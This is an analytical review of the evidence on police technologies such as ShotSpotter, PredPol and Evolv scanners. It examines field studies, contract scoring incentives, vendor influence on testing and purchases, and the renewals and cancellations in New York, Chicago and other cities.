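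Suppose an area with gunshot detection had 60 shootings a year and two neighborhoods without it had 40 and 80. Giving each neighborhood a weight of one half gives a comparison area with 60. If their shootings later rise to 50 and 90, we would expect 70 in the covered area without the system. An actual count of 70 would mean the system had no effect, even though shootings rose, and 56 would mean a 20 percent reduction. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis 250 times, each time treating a different set of streets as if it had the system.

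| Kansas City, after installation to 2019 | Covered streets | Comparison | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic evidence collected | 476 | 365 | +30% | +7% to +59% |
| Guns recovered | 1,939 | 1,744 | +11% | 0% to +24% |
| 911 calls about gunfire | 5,665 | 7,286 | −22% | −29% to −14% |
| Fatal shootings | 107 | 108 | −1% | −26% to +31% |
| Nonfatal shootings | 389 | 395 | −1% | −24% to +15% |
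| Other gun assaults and robberies | 1,768 | 1,784 | −1% | −10% to +8% |

The researchers say the covered streets and the comparison group matched perfectly before installation, but their table lists 1,091 gun assaults and robberies in the covered streets and 460 in the comparison group. This is probably a misprint, because every other feature matches almost exactly. If the figures are correct, the last row of results means little.

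### More evidence, but no more solved cases

The 30 percent increase in ballistic evidence is the best sign that ShotSpotter helped investigators in Kansas City. However, evidence also rose 30 percent in the surrounding quarter-mile, outside the area the researchers counted as covered. They interpret this as the benefit spreading to nearby streets, but a broader police effort to collect casings in that part of the city would produce the same pattern. The increase in the surrounding streets began around early 2015, a year after the police opened a gun-crime intelligence center.

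Alerts seem to produce more evidence mainly by sending officers to additional scenes. In Durham, alerts without a 911 call led to 71 more incidents with casings or other evidence, almost doubling the total. When police had both an alert and a call, they were no more likely to find evidence than with a call alone. In Kansas City, too, officers were not significantly more likely to recover casings or guns from shootings with victims in the covered area. Chicago was a partial exception, since the odds of recovering a gun were 45 percent higher at fatal shootings in covered districts, but not at nonfatal ones.

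Police did not solve significantly more shootings in Kansas City or Chicago. Piza and colleagues compared the odds that police cleared a shooting in covered areas with the odds for shootings elsewhere, which they weighted to resemble the covered ones. Kansas City had 109 covered fatal shootings, too few for a useful estimate. For Chicago's 1,042 covered fatal shootings, the odds were 2 percent lower, with a range from 22 percent lower to 24 percent higher. For 9,338 nonfatal shootings, the odds were 9 percent higher, with a range from 3 percent lower to 22 percent higher. A modest improvement is still possible, but the team found seven earlier studies of investigations, and none had detected one.

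This method could miss the value of casings to other investigations. A casing from an empty street may match a gun used in a murder elsewhere, possibly outside the covered area. SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit’s Gunshot Detection Debate* emphasizes such matches and says that police in Detroit recover casings after about 12 percent of alerts. None of these studies tracked whether the casings helped solve cases. Topper and Ferrazares did examine district totals in Chicago and found no significant change in gun arrests or solved gun crimes.

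Raw arrest counts don't show how many arrests police would have made anyway after a 911 call. SoundThinking credits its Detroit system with 373 arrests in 2024, equal to about 5 percent of a typical year's alerts. The University of Michigan's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, an advocacy briefing from May 2026, cites a study by Dawson Kinsman and colleagues in which only two of nearly 6,000 alerts resulted in an arrest. The two counts must measure different things. The Kinsman study also estimated the system's effect on arrests more directly and found no change in Detroit's arrests for homicides or nonfatal shootings. Durham's seven additional incidents with an arrest amount to about one for every 118 alerts without a 911 call.

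### Did more victims survive?

Even if ShotSpotter doesn't prevent shootings, it could save lives if it got wounded people to a hospital sooner. Anna Goldenberg and colleagues examined 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey. Police and ambulances arrived faster after an alert, and police drove the victim to the hospital themselves in 36 percent of those cases, compared with 4 percent of cases reported through 911. Death rates did not differ significantly. SoundThinking's summary of the study mentions the faster police response but not the result for deaths.

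The most favorable estimate comes from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which compared shootings on either side of the borders between police districts with and without ShotSpotter. About 17 percent of victims died overall, and the death rate was about 4 percentage points lower with the system. Applied to the 2,124 shootings in covered areas in 2023, that difference would mean about 85 lives saved a year. The researchers published the estimate in a newspaper opinion article and put the chance that it was right at about three in four, well below the usual standard. SoundThinking says in its article that ShotSpotter "directly contributes to" saving about 85 victims a year and mentions the uncertainty only in the appendix.

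The Kansas City counts don't support such a large effect, but they can't rule it out. In the covered streets, 21.6 percent of shootings were fatal, compared with 21.5 percent in the comparison area. With about 500 shootings in each area, a true difference of 4 points could easily go unnoticed.

Any lives saved would also have to be weighed against slower responses to other calls. Topper and Ferrazares found that Chicago police arrived 69 seconds later at calls for medical help. Ambulance crews there wait for police when a scene may be dangerous, but no one has measured whether the delay caused any deaths. The effect on survival is probably the most important one that still lacks a good test.

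### Did shootings fall?

In Kansas City, shootings were almost exactly as common as expected from the comparison. The study is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but its uncertainty ranges still include a reduction of about a quarter, which would be useful. The range is narrower for other gun assaults and robberies, but many of those crimes involve no gunfire for a microphone to detect.

In their first results from Chicago, Piza and colleagues found an average of about 16 more fatal and 78 more nonfatal shootings per covered area than in the comparisons, across ten stages of the rollout. One district had 125 fatal shootings, compared with a predicted 62. Gunshot detection is very unlikely to have caused that doubling. The comparisons probably failed because Chicago installed the system in its most violent districts first. By the end, covered areas had 80 percent of the city's fatal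 shootings, which left few similar streets to compare them with.

Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024), in *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, analyzed the rollout again by comparing police districts with synthetic comparison districts. They found no effect on fatal shootings, nonfatal shootings or other gun crime, but found that police recovered more guns. This result is more believable than the earlier one, but the difference between them shows how much the answer for Chicago depends on the comparison used.

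Most studies elsewhere had similar results. Mares and Blackburn's first study of St. Louis compared two covered neighborhoods with four similar ones, and their second followed the later expansion and a four-month shutdown in 2016. Neither found a significant change in reported gun or violent crime. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues compared 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant change in gun homicides or in arrests for murder or weapons offenses. Because their study compared whole counties, it was unlikely to detect a local benefit. In Kansas City, for example, a 20 percent fall in shootings in the covered area would reduce the citywide total by only about 3 percent.

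Calls about gunfire fell much more often than shootings did. They were about 30 percent lower in St. Louis and 22 percent lower in Kansas City. That could mean less gunfire, but residents may also stop calling once they know the microphones are there. Kinsman and colleagues found that ShotSpotter reduced gunshot calls in Detroit by 42 percent, and that calls began to rise again the following year. If people stop calling, some alerts merely replace reports the city used to get for free, so a fall in calls is a poor measure of success for this product.

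Detroit also produced a more favorable result. The city had spent $7 million on ShotSpotter, according to Michigan Advance's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026). Davis et al. compared neighborhoods that received the system in March 2021 with others that received it in October 2022, a sensible comparison because the city chose both groups for coverage. Relative to the later group, violent crime fell 6.5 percent in the earlier group and nonviolent crime rose 8.5 percent. Neither change was statistically significant by the usual standard, so Davis et al.'s conclusion that the technology reduces violent crime is too strong.

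The clearest exceptions are two studies by Mares and his center at Southern Illinois University. In Winston-Salem, serious assaults and homicides fell 24 percent in the covered area, and SoundThinking cites an estimated return of $15 to $25 for every dollar spent. In Cincinnati, gun assaults fell 46 percent relative to other neighborhoods. Mares had found no such effect in St. Louis, so he doesn't report only favorable results. The Winston-Salem drop is just within the range of effects on shootings consistent with the Kansas City data, but the Cincinnati drop is far outside it. Either the system worked much better in Cincinnati or the neighborhoods differed in a way the study missed. Evidence that Cincinnati police also made more arrests after alerts would make the first explanation more plausible.

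## Why did public buyers purchase and renew with so little evidence?

Many buyers signed contracts before researchers had done the field studies. Alhambra, California, bought PredPol in 2012, three years before the company's founders published their trial. New York's police signed their first ShotSpotter contract in 2014, ten years before the Kansas City evaluation came out. Having little evidence is normal for a new product, but it is harder to explain why buyers used these products for years, and often bought more, without finding out whether they worked.

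### Free trials and grants

A free trial removes the easiest reason to refuse a product, which is its price. In 2025 the security company Alarm.com offered Chicago six months of its gunshot sensors at no charge but did not say what they would cost afterward, according to CBS News' *Chicago to test new gunshot detection pilot system on South Side*. The sensors detect muzzle flash as well as sound. At a demonstration that an alderman organized, they responded to a prop gun but not to a popping balloon or a nail gun. A few sounds chosen in advance can't show how often the sensors would be right on a city street. The city said the offer was outside its official process, and Alarm.com had not answered the city's earlier request for information from vendors.

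A pilot can also let a vendor avoid competitors. OPB's *Portland city officials avoid competitive process for gunshot detection pilot* (2022) describes friendly text messages between a ShotSpotter salesman and a Portland, Oregon, police captain. The captain had suggested that a civilian oversight group contact the salesman directly, apparently to keep the emails out of public records.

Grants have a similar effect because the buyer is spending someone else's money. For example, a federal grant paid for Shreveport's forecasting model. Los Angeles was getting PredPol free by 2019. Years earlier, its police had said in reply to a records request that they had no contract with the company, which meant there were no performance terms to enforce.

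Cheap pilots can still be a good idea, but a pilot that tests adoption can succeed without anyone learning whether crime fell. Azavea's *New York City Police Department*, a price proposal for HunchLab, argues that vendors should give governments low-cost ways to test a product before they commit to it. The company offered two years of the software in up to three precincts. The proposal promised "validation of adoption within the agency", which means finding out whether officers would use the forecasts.

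### Customers as references

Police chiefs often rely on other chiefs' experience. According to a press article in a City of Toronto council file, ShotSpotter won over more than 90 police departments "relying largely on anecdotal success" and referrals from other police. Other chiefs can tell a buyer whether a product is easy to use and whether the company responds to its customers, but their experience is poor evidence of whether the product reduces crime, since each chief has seen only what happened in one city after buying it.

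At least one PredPol contract required the customer to help promote the company. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013) quotes an SF Weekly investigation of PredPol's agreement with Alhambra. The city paid $27,500 and agreed to provide testimonials on request, introduce PredPol to other agencies, host visitors from those agencies and take part in joint press conferences. It is unclear whether Alhambra got a lower price in return.

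PredPol later presented Alhambra as a success in a press release. Citing the police chief, the company reported that car burglaries fell 21 percent and auto thefts 8 percent in the first year. The chief may have sincerely believed the software deserved the credit, but his city had agreed to supply an endorsement. The figures are also simple before-and-after comparisons.

Some buyers questioned PredPol more closely than others. San Francisco's police were invited early to try it, and their chief information officer, Susan Merritt, asked whether it could forecast homicides. The company's representative admitted that it could not. By late 2013 the department still had not signed, partly because it doubted the product's effectiveness. Atlanta's police chief, George Turner, had started using PredPol in July 2013. "I'm not really concerned about the formulas," he said, in a Forbes article excerpted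 by Santa Cruz Tech Beat (2015). A chief who doesn't examine the formulas still needs some other way to tell whether the forecasts help.

### Who controls the data and the tests

Vendors sometimes try to influence how a buyer tests their product. When New York's police were comparing forecasting software, PredPol wrote that the planned test would "not yield correct predictive accuracy results" and asked for a "mild" adjustment. The company wanted to explain by telephone because the explanation involved proprietary information. PredPol may have been right, but if a vendor and a buyer change a test in private, nobody else can judge whether they corrected a flaw or made the test easier to pass.

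The New York City Comptroller found that SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, does not tell the city's police exactly where its microphones are. This made it difficult for auditors to check how the department had chosen its coverage areas. There is a good reason for the secrecy, which the Policing Project had recommended in its privacy audit along with other limits on access to the recordings. But it makes it harder for the police to work out whether the system missed a shooting because of a gap in the network or a broken sensor. Outsiders may learn even less, since SoundThinking denied a public records request in a March 2024 letter that the UChicago Justice Project has posted.

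Vendors also fund or help conduct some of the research, as with SoundThinking's accuracy audits and PredPol's Los Angeles trial. These studies can be informative, and they are convenient for a buyer with no evaluation budget. But the vendor usually chooses the question, which may not be the one the buyer needs answered.

### New York's ten years with ShotSpotter

New York's police had better data than most buyers. When the pilot began in March 2015, they started recording whether officers could confirm each alert. Brooklyn Defender Services found that the confirmation rate had been low throughout. Officers recovered a gun after fewer than 0.9 percent of alerts and made an arrest after 0.7 percent. The department did not publish these results, and it kept expanding the system.

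| Date | Agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First contract, for one year | 5 areas, about 15 square miles |
| August 2015 | Amendment | 8 areas |
| 2016 | Second contract | 20 areas, about 60 square miles |
| After 2016 | Four amendments | 90 square miles |
| 2021 | Renewal to December 2024, for $22 million | |
| February 2025 | Renewal to December 2027, for about $21.8 million | |

The low confirmation rate did not prove that ShotSpotter was failing, but it was a good reason to investigate before quadrupling the coverage.

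Since March 2022, the contract has let the city claim money back when ShotSpotter's score falls below 90 percent, but the score covers only some of the ways the system can fail.

| What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The system misses an outdoor shooting | Lowers it |
| The software or a reviewer dismisses a real gunshot | Lowers it |
| A firework or backfire sets off an alert | Raises it slightly |
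| The system misses a shot from a gun with a silencer, or one of .25 caliber or smaller | None |

A reviewer who is unsure about a sound can therefore hurt the score by dismissing it but not by sending an alert. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s Oversight of ShotSpotter Technology* (2024) calls this "a strong incentive to over-report". The confirmation rate fell in the months the auditors sampled, which is consistent with over-reporting. But the company had also been moving and replacing sensors in Harlem to catch more gunfire, which could have increased false alerts even if reviewers behaved the same way.

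The penalty is small. If a borough's score is too low in at least two months of a quarter, the city gets back two weeks of that borough's fees. Even if every borough failed in every quarter, the city would recover eight weeks of fees a year, or about 15 percent.

Buyers probably write standards around missed shootings because people complain about those failures. South Side Weekly's *Missed Shots* describes a 2022 shooting in Chicago that critically wounded two men. A city official complained the next day. A false alert just sends officers to an empty street. In New York in June 2023, officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each alert they couldn't confirm and 20 minutes on each one they judged unfounded.

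The comptroller's auditors discussed the low confirmation rates with the department in September 2023, 15 months before the contract expired. They made five recommendations in their final report in June 2024. The department agreed to enforce the existing 90 percent standard and to pay invoices on time. It took no position on developing a better standard or publishing more data. It rejected only the recommendation to complete a more thorough evaluation before any renewal, which it called "not feasible". The auditors replied that almost six months remained before the contract expired.

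The department said it was open to a better standard but that the auditors had not proposed one, which was a fair point. Its complaint that the confirmation rate leaves out later evidence was weaker, because the department could have tracked that evidence itself.

The New York police went ahead with the renewal, but on February 5, 2025, the comptroller refused to register the new contract for reasons unrelated to whether ShotSpotter worked. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the contract included an optional fourth year, at $85,097 per square mile, that the city's rules did not allow, and the police had not obtained the required legal approvals. The comptroller could review only the procedure, so he could not act on his office's audit.

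Thirteen days later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million, or roughly $7.3 million a year. The company said its average monthly "accuracy" in New York in 2024 had been 94 percent. If that was the contract score, it did not count false alerts.

### Who gets the blame

Shootings continue whether a city renews or cancels its contract for gunshot sensors. After a cancellation, people can ask whether the sensors would have brought help sooner to each new victim. If a city renews a useless system, few people think to blame the official who signed the contract, because the shootings look like ones that would have happened anyway.

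Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, canceled ShotSpotter in September 2024. CWB Chicago, a local news site critical of him, has a page called "Brandon's Bodies". *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology* (Hecke, 2026) reports that the site has found 98 cases since the cancellation in which shooting victims seemed to wait a long time for help in areas that ShotSpotter used to cover. Of those victims, 61 percent died, compared with 21 percent of everyone shot in Chicago in 2026.

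That comparison can't show how many people died because of the cancellation. The site looked for victims whom nobody found quickly, and people who can't call for help are more likely to be badly wounded or already dead. Hecke gives no count of similar cases from the years when the city had ShotSpotter, and the system missed about three in ten homicides and nonfatal shootings. Even so, some of the 98 might have lived if an alert had sent police to them.

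The slower responses to other 911 calls that Topper and Ferrazares found in Chicago may also have led to deaths, but nobody could list those victims. When New York's police rejected the recommendation to evaluate first, they warned that not renewing "may endanger the public" but did not discuss whether answering the alerts slowed responses to other calls.

Judges in Kentucky seem to have responded to blame in a similar way, becoming more lenient when they could point to an official recommendation. City officials may find it safest to put off the decision. *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all* (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026) reports that ShotSpotter was still running in New Bedford, Massachusetts, in August 2026, after the contract had expired. The city was in new talks with the company.

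### The case for buying anyway

Besides fear of blame, a low price and equipment the city already owns can also be reasons to renew. On December 2, 2026, Phoenix's council voted 8 to 1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, a rival gunshot detection system. According to Buchanan's *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (2026), the police budget is $1.1 billion, so FireFLY will cost about 0.1 percent of it a year. The city already owned the 291 sensors but needed the subscription to keep using them. Some councils are more concerned about the price. Detroit's renewed ShotSpotter by a single vote in June 2026, for $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026).

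The possible benefit is large compared with what buyers pay. US agencies usually value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that measure, New York's system would be worth its $7.3 million a year if it saved one life each year. It also takes a modest amount of officers' time. In June 2023, police spent 427 hours on alerts they couldn't confirm, the work of about three full-time officers, or about six if two officers answered each alert.

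Officers have reason to value the alerts. New York's auditors found that police reached the scene of gunfire 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call. The department objected that this comparison ignores the time people take to call. If New Yorkers are about as slow to call as people in Kansas City, the real advantage is around three minutes. Alerts can also include the number of shots the sensors picked up and whether there seems to be more than one shooter.

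Some residents also want gunshot detection technology. In November 2026, Chicago voters overwhelmingly supported bringing it back in a nonbinding referendum, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The question was easy to support because it described technology "that informs first responders when gunshots are detected" and did not mention false alerts or cost. But Buganski (2026) reported in *Nearly a year later, Chicago still hasn't chosen a ShotSpotter successor* that families affected by gun violence had also been pressing the city for a replacement.

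Vendors can help create the appearance of local demand. SoundThinking notes that the Portland oversight group of residents and clergy recommended that the city invest in ShotSpotter. OPB's *Gunshot detection company investigated for possible violations of Portland lobbying laws* (2023) reports that the company's representatives had worked closely with members of that group, and with senior police, for more than a year. The members may have reached the same view without this contact, but it makes their recommendation weaker evidence of what residents wanted.

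Finally, a product may work even if no study has proved it. The Kansas City results are compatible with a useful reduction in shootings, and most studies of gunshot detection examined ShotSpotter, not FireFLY. A city of ordinary size may have too few shootings to measure a modest effect, so it would be unreasonable to expect every buyer to prove a fall in gun violence before signing.

That argument is strongest for a first purchase or an untested product. It gets weaker with each renewal, because by then the buyer could have measured a good deal without a randomized trial. In 2021, researchers at Arizona State University found "preliminary support" for FireFLY and called for a more rigorous study. Five years later, a Phoenix police commander told Buchanan that an internal evaluation had found that response times in the targeted areas fell from 18 minutes to 12. He said crime had also fallen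 there, but acknowledged that there were too many other factors to credit FireFLY. Buchanan had asked for the department's recent evaluations but had not received them when the article was published.

The system's small cost is also a reason to evaluate it, because a study need not cost much either. The federal grant for the Kansas City and Chicago evaluation was about $500,000, or 2 percent of New York's latest renewal. New York's police justified ShotSpotter by its speed but had not compared their response times for its alerts with those for 911 calls about outdoor gunfire. The auditors made the comparison using records the department already kept. If saving one life a year is enough to justify the system, losing one a year to slower responses elsewhere would cancel the benefit, and a city that measures neither effect can't tell which is happening.

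## What led buyers to cancel, and what happened afterwards?

Cities often renewed these products without good evidence that they worked, and several cancelled them on evidence that was not much stronger. Evaluations sometimes gave officials a reason to cancel, but tight budgets, elections and lack of use usually mattered at least as much. The table lists some of the best-known cases.

| Product and buyer | Ended | Evidence at the time | Reason given | What followed |
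|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter, Charlotte, North Carolina | 2016 | The city's own results | Too little return for the cost | No replacement at the time |
| ShotSpotter, San Antonio, Texas | 2017 | Police counts of arrests and guns | Few arrests for the money | No replacement at the time |
| PredPol, Kent, England | 2018 | Forecasts beat an analyst's, but no good evidence of less crime | Cost and overall effectiveness | No replacement at the time |
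| Strategic Subjects List, Chicago | 2019 | RAND study found no measurable benefit | No public announcement; the inspector general later criticized unreliable scores | No replacement at the time |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | 2020 | Inspector general could not judge the effect | Pandemic budget pressure | The department's own data program |
| ShotSpotter, Durham, North Carolina | After a one-year pilot | Pilot with an outside evaluation built in | Council divided over its value and over policing in the covered area | No replacement at the time |
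| ShotSpotter, Chicago | 2024 | Audit, several field studies | Campaign promise; ineffective, costly, too much policing | Search for a new system, then a pilot plan |

Cost comes up in most of these cases, but a police chief who says a system isn't worth its price is partly making a claim about its results. San Antonio's police credited ShotSpotter with four arrests and seven guns in a little over a year. These counts have the same weakness as the arrest totals SoundThinking cites in ShotSpotter's favor. They may still have been reason enough to cancel, since a city can drop a product that has shown so few results without proving that it failed.

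Buyers who cite their budget may also have other reasons for canceling. Los Angeles's police chief cited cost for ending the use of PredPol in 2020, but the company had supplied it free the year before, and activists had campaigned against it for years as biased. Performance was also only part of the argument in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which is ending its use of ShotSpotter. Opponents there pointed out that the microphones were in neighborhoods where banks had once refused to lend, according to Massachusetts Peace Action's *ShotSpotter Surveillance To End in Cambridge* (2026).

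Durham came closest to letting an evaluation inform the decision. It ran a fixed-length pilot and had outside researchers measure the results. SoundThinking quotes one of them, Philip Cook, calling the city "a model for how it should be done". But the researchers could not tell whether the system affected gun violence, so council members still had to judge the value of faster responses and a few more arrests.

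### Geolitica closed, but its business moved

Geolitica, formerly PredPol, shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a company better known for gunshot detection, hired its engineers, acquired some of its patents and took over customers. SoundThinking already owned HunchLab, the software used in the Philadelphia experiment, and was selling patrol-planning software based on it. The same company therefore ended up with two of the crime forecasting products that researchers had tested most thoroughly.

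A police department could move from PredPol to the new vendor without finding out whether PredPol had worked. A change of name and owner makes it easy for a buyer to overlook PredPol's results, although those results don't automatically apply to the new software, which might be better or worse.

### Evolv and the schools' way out

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that are meant to detect weapons without making people empty their pockets. New York's police tried them at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. In 2,749 scans, the machines gave 118 false alarms (4.3 percent of scans) and found 12 knives and no guns. Only about one alarm in eleven involved a weapon. The pilot could not measure the detection rate, because nobody searched riders who didn't set off an alarm.

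In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of deceiving customers. The company had advertised that its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the complaint, the scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing at school, and everyday items often set them off. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement order barred it from making unsupported claims and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts, most of which ran for several years.

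A pilot like the subway's lets a buyer test a product before committing, while the federal order helped schools that had already committed based on the company's claims. The order did not settle whether the scanners were worth having, and satisfied schools could keep them. But a buyer locked into a long contract has little reason to measure a product's performance, because it can't easily act on the results.

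### Chicago switched off ShotSpotter

Chicago's cancellation began as a campaign promise. Mayor Brandon Johnson announced in February 2024 that he would not renew the contract, then agreed to keep the system running through the Democratic convention in August and into September, according to South Side Weekly. The alerts stopped on September 22.

Most of the city council objected, and 34 members voted to take the decision away from Johnson, who ignored them, according to the Miami Herald's *Mayor Brandon Johnson touts faster Chicago police responses post-ShotSpotter* (2026). The council passed another measure to keep the system 33 to 14, but he vetoed it, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Gunshot detection system to be launched in Chicago's Back of the Yards*.

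The research gave Johnson reasonable support. Eric Piza, who led the Kansas City and Chicago evaluation, wrote in Vital City that canceling "makes sense" on the evidence, whatever the political motives. But Johnson overstated the case. *Gunshot detection tech's future on Chicago ballots as Johnson pushes pilot* (Reed, 2026) quotes him as saying that the inspector general's reports showed ShotSpotter to be "an ineffective tool", though the inspector general had not tested whether the alerts did any good.

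Police data presented around the time of the cancellation also bear on the claim that ShotSpotter saved lives. According to CBS News, officers gave aid to 143 gunshot victims after alerts from January through August 2024, but only seven of those cases had no 911 call, a rate of about ten a year. If the system saved 85 lives a year, as the University of Chicago Crime Lab estimated, nearly all of them must have been people whom police would have heard about anyway but reached sooner because of an alert. The 2.4 minutes that alerts saved on average could matter to someone bleeding heavily, but it is much less clear whether they could save that many people.

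The council concluded that the city would benefit from a full cost-benefit analysis only at a hearing weeks after the ShotSpotter contract expired, too late to affect the decision to cancel (McDevitt, 2026, *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call*).

### The search for a system that is "95 percent accurate"

Chicago remained interested in gunshot detection after the cancellation. A member of a working group that advised the mayor told South Side Weekly reporters Daley and Blaisdell that the group had wanted an acoustic system, but not ShotSpotter as the company then operated it. The city asked for bids in early 2025. According to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*, its requirements included citywide coverage and the ability to report an incident's location within 60 seconds "with 95% accuracy". Nine companies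 responded, including SoundThinking.

ShotSpotter would meet the accuracy requirement by SoundThinking's own count but fall far short of it by a count of confirmed alerts. Chicago would need separate targets for precision, detection rate and location error, and a way to check each.

Chicago has also asked for considerably more coverage than it has budgeted for, unless a replacement turns out to be much cheaper than ShotSpotter. The city set aside $9 million for a replacement in 2025, and its 2026 budget has $5 million that it could use. At the price per square mile in the optional year of New York's rejected ShotSpotter contract, covering Chicago's 235 square miles would cost about $20 million a year, and $5 million would cover about 59 square miles. A competitor might charge much less, and using cameras or sensors that the city already owns could reduce the cost.

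By June 2026 Chicago had still not chosen a vendor, and its procurement department had until February 2027 to do so (Gallardo, 2026, *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*). In October the mayor's administration instead announced a pilot in six police districts, which some aldermen called a delaying tactic, according to Reed.

On November 18, two weeks after the referendum, the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The council vote was 43 to 7, and the referendum result was 72 percent in favor, according to Focal News' *Chicago City Council to Weigh Divvy Contract Extension and Gunshot Detection Pilot* (2026).

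The pilot has meanwhile become broader and vaguer. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city is revising its plan. Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026) reports that officials expect to test several technologies and might begin in early 2027, but as of mid-November had set no start date and confirmed no vendors. One candidate is ZeroEyes, which uses AI to look for visible guns in security camera footage and has people check each image before sending an alert. The transit agency credits it with 30 arrests since 2024. ZeroEyes could detect a gun before anyone fires it, but it can't detect a shot on a street without cameras, so testing it would reveal little about whether the city needs microphones.

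### Did other emergencies get a faster response?

In May 2026, the UChicago Justice Project, led by sociologist Rob Vargas, published *Chicago After Shotspotter*, an online map of what had changed since the shutdown. It reports that in police beats (small patrol areas) where ShotSpotter had operated, officers reached Priority 1 calls that did not involve gunshots an average of 4.2 minutes sooner in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before. Johnson called the analysis "clear evidence" that the city was moving in the right direction.

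Critics quickly pointed out that the "before" period was mostly spring and summer and the "after" period mostly fall and winter, when Chicago gets fewer urgent calls. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) added that responses had also become faster in beats that never had the sensors. The Justice Project also compared the same months in different years, which accounts for ordinary seasonal differences.

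| Periods compared | Improvement in former ShotSpotter beats | Improvement in other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.22 minutes | 2.04 minutes | 2.18 minutes |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.36 minutes | 1.10 minutes | 1.26 minutes |

The relevant figure is the difference between the two kinds of beat, which falls from about two minutes to 1.26 when the same months are compared. SoundThinking had predicted that a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect. That prediction was too confident, but the Justice Project gives no margin of error, so the remaining difference could still be chance.

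SoundThinking's best point is about timing. It used the project's own data to compare the two groups of beats month by month. In July and August 2024, with the system still on, response times in the two groups were almost equal. In October and November, with it off, the former ShotSpotter beats were 0.5 to 0.7 minutes faster. Their lead grew to more than two minutes in December and stayed there through February. If the shutdown freed officers to answer other calls, most of the benefit should have appeared at once, and it should have been larger in summer, when more gunfire produces more alerts. SoundThinking attributes the difference to a seasonal pattern that it says recurs every year, but its table covers only twelve months, so it can't show that the pattern recurs.

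Missing records make all these figures less reliable. Chicago officers logged their arrival for only 49.3 percent of 6.5 million dispatched calls from 2017 through 2021, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026). The police said they would remind officers to report their status. If officers in some areas started logging more of their quick arrivals, the average response time would appear to improve even if officers arrived no faster.

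Leaving out gunshot calls is easier to defend. Vargas told WTTW News in *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) that police data did not always distinguish ShotSpotter alerts from 911 reports of gunfire. Calls about other emergencies are also the right ones for testing whether alerts delayed help for a heart attack. But without gunshot calls, the results cover only the likely benefits of the shutdown and miss its likely harm, slower help for people who have been shot.

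The direction of the result is still believable, mainly because an earlier and better study by Topper and Ferrazares found that officers took nearly two minutes longer to reach Priority 1 calls after ShotSpotter was introduced. A gain of one or two minutes after it was removed is about what one would expect. City Journal doubts that the alerts could have had such a large effect, since only 2,000 to 3,000 a month had no matching 911 call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls. That is a fair challenge to both studies.

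### Homicides fell, but not only where the sensors had been

The Justice Project also compared crime in the first nine months of 2024 and 2025. Homicides fell 32 percent in the former ShotSpotter beats, compared with about 28 percent citywide, according to WTTW News' *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed*. Violent crime fell by almost the same amount in those beats as it did citywide. The project made similar calculations for other sets of beats, many of which overlap.

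| Beats | Change in violent crime | Change in homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Former ShotSpotter beats | −11.3% | −32.1% |
| Beats with police crime hot spots | −11.1% | −33.6% |
| Beats with hot spots served by "Peacekeepers" (outreach workers) | −12.4% | −63.2% |
| Whole city | −11% | −28% |

Readers could credit the fall in killings in this table to turning off the microphones, police work in hot spots or outreach workers, because none of the rows shows what would have happened otherwise. Murder had dropped by nearly half in four years both in Chicago and nationally, according to City Journal.

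The citywide figure is also a poor comparison because it includes the former ShotSpotter beats. If those beats had about 80 percent of the city's homicides, the same as their share of fatal shootings late in the rollout, then homicides in the rest of the city fell by only about 12 percent. That makes the gap look much bigger, but the estimate depends on a rough assumption and on the small number of killings in quieter neighborhoods. It's also hard to see why removing microphones would prevent a fifth of murders.

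A before-and-after comparison can just as easily favor ShotSpotter. Before the shutdown, 17 percent of Chicago's shooting victims died, according to the Crime Lab. In 2026, the figure is 21 percent, according to CWB Chicago. The increase is about the size the Crime Lab's estimate would predict in areas that lost the system. But the two figures come from different counts, and the share of victims who die also depends on the guns used and where the bullets hit. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to blame the shutdown for the increase, just as it is a mistake to credit it for the fall in homicides.

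Vargas was inconsistent about how much his results showed. He told WTTW News it was "clear that ShotSpotter wasted officers' time". Two weeks later he told aldermen, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers," according to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*. He claimed, more carefully, that the predicted catastrophe had not happened. He was right about that, since killings fell to a 60-year low in 2025, but such a large decline could easily hide a smaller harm.

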